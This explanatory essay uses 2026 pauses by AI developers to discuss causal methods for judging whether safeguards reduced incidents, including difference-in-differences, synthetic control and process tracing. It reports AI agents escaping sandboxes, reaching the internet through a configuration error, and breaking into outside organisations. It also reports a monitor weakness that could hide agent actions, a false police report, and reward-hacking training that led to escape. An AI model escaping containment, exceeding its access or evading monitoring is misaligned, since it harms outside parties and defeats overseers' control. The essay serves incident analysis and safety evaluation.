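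| Developer and time | What stopped | What changed in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July break-in | Model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | A more limited way to execute code, and a separate decision on each workload |
| Anthropic, summer | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | A classifier that blocks escape attempts, and stronger isolation |
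| OpenAI, two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more alignment training |
| OpenAI, 11 days to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Tighter network restrictions, and repairs to flaws that test agents found |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the August pause: the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). In a causal diagram, past harm and capability therefore both have arrows into the pause.

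About a month after that announcement, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This led to the pause, which lasted 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of agents tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted environments and found previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed without internet access.

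Later in October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, described weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

Anthropic went further in October and cut live internet access for all internal evaluations of its agents. Its review had found that models exploited websites and that one agent sent Philadelphia police a false murder report, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests*. On 30 November it announced that it would delay its next model's pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, by at least six weeks.

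The September escape shows that the August changes hadn't closed every route to the internet. The August pause may still have helped, since there might have been more escapes, or worse ones, without it.

A pause reduces harm while it lasts, because an agent that isn't running can't break into anything. Its effect after the restart is harder to predict. A developer that stopped for two weeks and changed nothing would presumably just delay its incidents by two weeks. A lasting benefit has to come through repairs (pause → repairs → harm), so the right comparison may be with a developer that makes the same repairs while training continues.

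### What a before-and-after comparison mixes together

The simplest way to judge the August pause would be to count incidents before and after it. The date an incident becomes public can be very different from the date it happened:

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reached the systems of three organisations | April to July | 30 July |
| Gemini broke into three companies | May | 18 September |
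| OpenAI's agents edited a teacher's chemistry wiki | May to July | September |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July | July |

All four of these incidents happened before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, but two were made public only after it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures by Anthropic and Google, and Fortune (2026) reported the wiki edits, which outside researchers had found.

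Databases can add to the confusion. In the OECD's incident monitor, the entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September, although the events ended in July. Another entry, *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), is about a pause, so anyone counting entries would count a safety measure as an incident.

Using event dates solves only part of the problem, because some recent incidents haven't come to light yet. Four months passed before Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins, and it did so after a newspaper's inquiry. Epidemiologists correct for such delays by estimating what share of cases they usually know about by a given time. If people normally discover 30% of incidents within a month, six known incidents from last month suggest about 20 in total. But this correction assumes that the delay is stable,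 and several things changed it in 2026:

- OpenAI started searching about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*.
- The company admitted that it hadn't disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, including about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. It promised a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported.
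- Both companies extended their monitoring to activity they hadn't watched before.

All three probably increase the number of known incidents, so they make the pauses look less effective than they were.

Chance has the opposite effect, because an unusually bad month is usually followed by a better one (regression to the mean). In an invented example, incidents occur independently at an average of four a month, and a developer pauses after any month with seven or more. Those months average 7.8 incidents and the months after them average 4, so a pause that did nothing would seem to cut incidents by nearly half.

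This error is less of a concern for Anthropic's November delay. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no security incident prompted it, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. If so, the company wasn't reacting to a recent peak when it chose the date.

But other changes make that delay hard to judge. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, began moving over 100 more employees, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The summer pauses also came with many repairs. If break-ins stop after October, the cause may be the ban on internet access rather than the earlier pauses.

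Finally, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so its agents were more capable after the pause than before it. Incidents could therefore rise even if the repairs prevented many of them. Some of this rise could even be an effect of the pause, through the feedback described earlier, in which safeguards make new releases possible.

### Data that would help

The developers could help most by running the same detector over logs from before and after the pause, so that the count doesn't change just because a new monitor is better than the old one. OpenAI's search of its old data could provide the first half of this comparison if the company searched its newer data the same way.

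Analysts also need to know how often agents had the opportunity to cause harm. Anthropic found three affected organisations in a review of 141,000 test runs, or about two per 100,000 runs. Analysts could compare rates before and after the pause if they had the number of runs with internet access in each week.

Both companies restarted their work in stages. Restart dates for each workload would let an analyst compare restarted workloads with those still waiting for repairs, at least for harms that occur inside the company. But the developers presumably restarted the safest workloads first, so the comparison would have confounding by indication. Engineers could avoid this by choosing the order of repairs at random when several equally risky workloads were ready but only one could be repaired at a time.

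Developers could also run the same test agents in copies of the old and new environments. If the agents escaped in 30 of 100 attempts in the old environment and 3 of 100 in the new one (invented figures), the repairs would have made escape harder. The test wouldn't show how often agents try to escape when nobody asks them to.

### Difference-in-differences and synthetic control

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group with the measure:

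Effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose a developer's incidents fall from 20 a month to 10 after a pause, while a rival's fall from 20 to 14. Subtracting the rival's change from the developer's gives an estimated effect of −10 − (−6) = −4, or four fewer incidents a month. This estimate is correct if the developer's incidents would also have fallen by six without the pause, an assumption called parallel trends. If the rival improved only because it copied the developer's repairs, and both companies' incidents would otherwise have stayed at 20, the true effect is ten fewer incidents a month and the estimate is too small by six.

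It is hard to find a suitable rival for comparison in the summer of 2026. Anthropic paused some work in the same weeks as OpenAI, and Google and Meta had to respond to their own break-ins. Some incidents can't be assigned to a developer. In September, agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. The evaluator Transluce said their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but didn't confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

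Synthetic control replaces the single rival with a weighted average of several, with the weights chosen so that the average's history closely matches the studied group's. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller (2010) used it to study California's 1988 tobacco control programme. They built a "synthetic California" from other American states and estimated that by 2000 the programme had cut annual cigarette sales by about 26 packs per person.

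To judge whether this could be chance, the study repeated the analysis for each of the 38 comparison states as if it had adopted the programme. California's divergence was the largest of the 39, relative to how well the method had matched each state's past. California would rank first by luck about once in 39 times, or 2.6%.

With AI developers, such a test can hardly succeed. If there are five comparable rivals, the best possible result is ranking first of six, which happens by chance 17% of the time. Matching also needs a long record of incidents before the pause, and many of the agents are too new to have one. The rivals must be unaffected by the pause, so interference is as much of a problem as with difference-in-differences.

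### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Sometimes an outside event creates a comparison group, and researchers call this a natural experiment. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, while people in neighbouring countries could still use it.

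David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of over 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries around the time Italy blocked ChatGPT. Using difference-in-differences, they found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Using synthetic control, they found that the ban increased the use of tools to bypass internet restrictions. Some people in Italy therefore kept access, so the study measured the effect of blocking ChatGPT rather than of not using it.

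In a later study of over 36,000 programmers, the same researchers found that less experienced Italian programmers temporarily produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. So even with a comparison group, the answer depended on which programmers and which outcomes they measured. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that the shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than those of less exposed firms.

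These studies measured some of the ban's downsides. They didn't measure privacy violations or harm to children, which were the regulator's reasons for acting, so we can't tell from them whether the ban made anyone safer. Four weeks would also be too short to detect a change in a rare harm.

The comparison worked because the ban applied on only one side of a border. A pause in training delays the same model for customers everywhere, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

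### Using clues from a single case

Historians and detectives often explain events that happened only once. They look for traces that one explanation would leave and another wouldn't, a method political scientists call process tracing. *Integrated Inferences*, by Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs (2023), combines process tracing with causal diagrams.

With a yes-or-no safeguard and a yes-or-no harm, there are four types of case. The safeguard prevents the harm, the safeguard causes it, the harm happens with or without the safeguard, or the harm doesn't happen in either case. Suppose a developer bars its agents from the internet in October and there is no break-in that month. This rules out the second and third types, so either the ban prevented a break-in or there wouldn't have been one anyway.

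Say an analyst gives each of these a probability of 0.5 and then looks for a clue, such as a log in which an agent tries to reach an outside system and the network refuses. The analyst judges that such a log would exist with probability 0.8 if the safeguard mattered and 0.2 if it didn't. When the log turns up, Bayes' rule gives

P(mattered | clue) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If a thorough search finds no such log, the probability falls to 0.2. A second log with the same two probabilities would raise it from 0.8 to 0.94, but only if the two logs were independent given each explanation. Two records of the same attempt would count as one clue.

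Sometimes one clue is enough to answer the question. The safeguard can only have prevented a break-in if some agent had a task that would otherwise have led it outside. If every agent was switched off for unrelated reasons that month, the safeguard can't have prevented one.

The diagram helps identify useful clues. Humphreys and Jacobs show that a clue can be informative only if, given what the analyst already knows, an open path connects it to the unknown part of the case. For example, we learn little from a press release written after a quiet month if the company would have written it whatever the reason for the quiet.

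The 0.8 and 0.2 are the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has a collection of past pauses to estimate them from. Changing the 0.2 to 0.6 would reduce the final answer from 0.8 to 0.57. Researchers could estimate the two figures by running agents with and without the safeguard, as in the incident replications, and counting how often a blocked attempt appears in the logs.

### The probability of necessity

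After an incident, people want to know whether a missing safeguard was to blame. Pearl's probability of necessity is the probability that the harm wouldn't have happened with the safeguard, given that the safeguard was absent and the harm did happen. Under two assumptions it is

PN = [P(h | no safeguard) − P(h | safeguard)] / P(h | no safeguard)

One assumption is that nothing confounds the safeguard and the harm, as in a randomised experiment. The other is monotonicity, which means the safeguard never causes harm. If 10% of deployments cause harm without the safeguard and 4% with it (invented figures), PN is 0.6, so the safeguard would have prevented harm in six of every ten harmful deployments that lacked it.

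If the safeguard sometimes causes harm, 0.6 is only a lower limit, because the safeguard must prevent one more case for each case it causes to bring the total down to 4%. Deployment records rarely satisfy the first assumption because of the confounding described earlier.

The answer is very different when the safeguard was present and nothing happened. Of every 100 deployments with the safeguard, 96 cause no harm, but only six of those would have caused harm without it. The probability that the safeguard mattered in a given harmless case is therefore 6/96, or about 6%. If the analyst of the quiet October had started from 6% instead of 50%, the same log would have raised the probability to 21%, not 80%. A good safeguard against a rare harm makes no difference in most periods when nothing goes wrong.

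### How investigators look for causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an incident into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as the tools an agent has; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. The term "cognitive errors" refers to visible mistakes and doesn't imply that agents think like people. System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the incident.

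The break-ins by Anthropic's models had possible causes in the test setup, the models' reasoning and their training. A mistake had left a test environment connected to the internet, while the instructions told Claude that it had no access. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic thinks the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and that flawed training environments had partly taught them to pursue a narrow task recklessly. Closing the connection would have prevented the break-ins, and a model that stopped when it noticed something odd might have avoided them too.

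Anthropic tested the explanation about training by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model didn't misbehave as much before this training, which is good evidence that such training can cause this behaviour. The test is weaker evidence about the real incidents, because Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws, whereas its review of the normal training mix flagged just over 10% for problems of various kinds.

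Ezell and colleagues want developers to log every input and output of each part of an agent, along with its reasoning, the exact version of the system, and the state of its tools. Public databases contain almost none of this. For example, an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Outsiders can't tell whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway, and the two problems need different fixes.

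Companies also have to keep logs until somebody needs them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic normally kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation. If nobody notices an incident for four months, the logs of it could already be gone.

Even complete logs don't show what would have happened if staff had acted differently. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through its network. Staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Stopping it might have prevented the break-in two weeks later, or agents in another evaluation might have found the same route. To find out, investigators would have to rerun the agents with and without what the agents had learned by 27 June.

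*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews how different bodies handle questions about the cause of an incident. On the European Commission's template, reporters describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave the root cause for a final report. On the OECD's, they state whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error. Without shared definitions, a pattern across incidents may just reflect which form people filled in. It is also unclear what counts as one incident, so OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations could represent one incident or more than 100.

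### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

Aviation investigators usually have a flight recorder and the wreckage, and many other aircraft of the same type are still flying. If investigators find a faulty part, airlines can replace it on all of those aircraft. Investigators also study near misses. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation staff since 1976, and reporting an honest mistake can protect a pilot from a penalty. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

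A lesson from one incident applies to the next only if the part of the system that failed has stayed the same. An open network connection is dangerous for almost any agent, so a lesson about sandboxes should still apply after the developer replaces the model. A lesson about how one model misread its instructions may be out of date within months, when that model is replaced.

Nuclear power is a closer match in one respect, because serious accidents are too rare for engineers to judge safety by counting them. They instead estimate how often each pump or valve fails and work out which combinations of failures would damage the reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also examines serious faults that caused no accident and estimates how close each came to damaging the core. The equivalent for AI would be to estimate how likely a break-in was after the alert of 27 June, whether or not one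 followed.

The calculation depends on how the failures are related. If an agent has to pass three barriers and each fails independently one time in 100, all three fail one time in a million. If a single shared flaw opens all three one time in 1,000, the risk is about 1,000 times higher. Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure, but AI agents, unlike valves, can search for ways around barriers. OpenAI's test agents found flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, so failure rates measured with ordinary software would probably understate how often such barriers fail against these agents.
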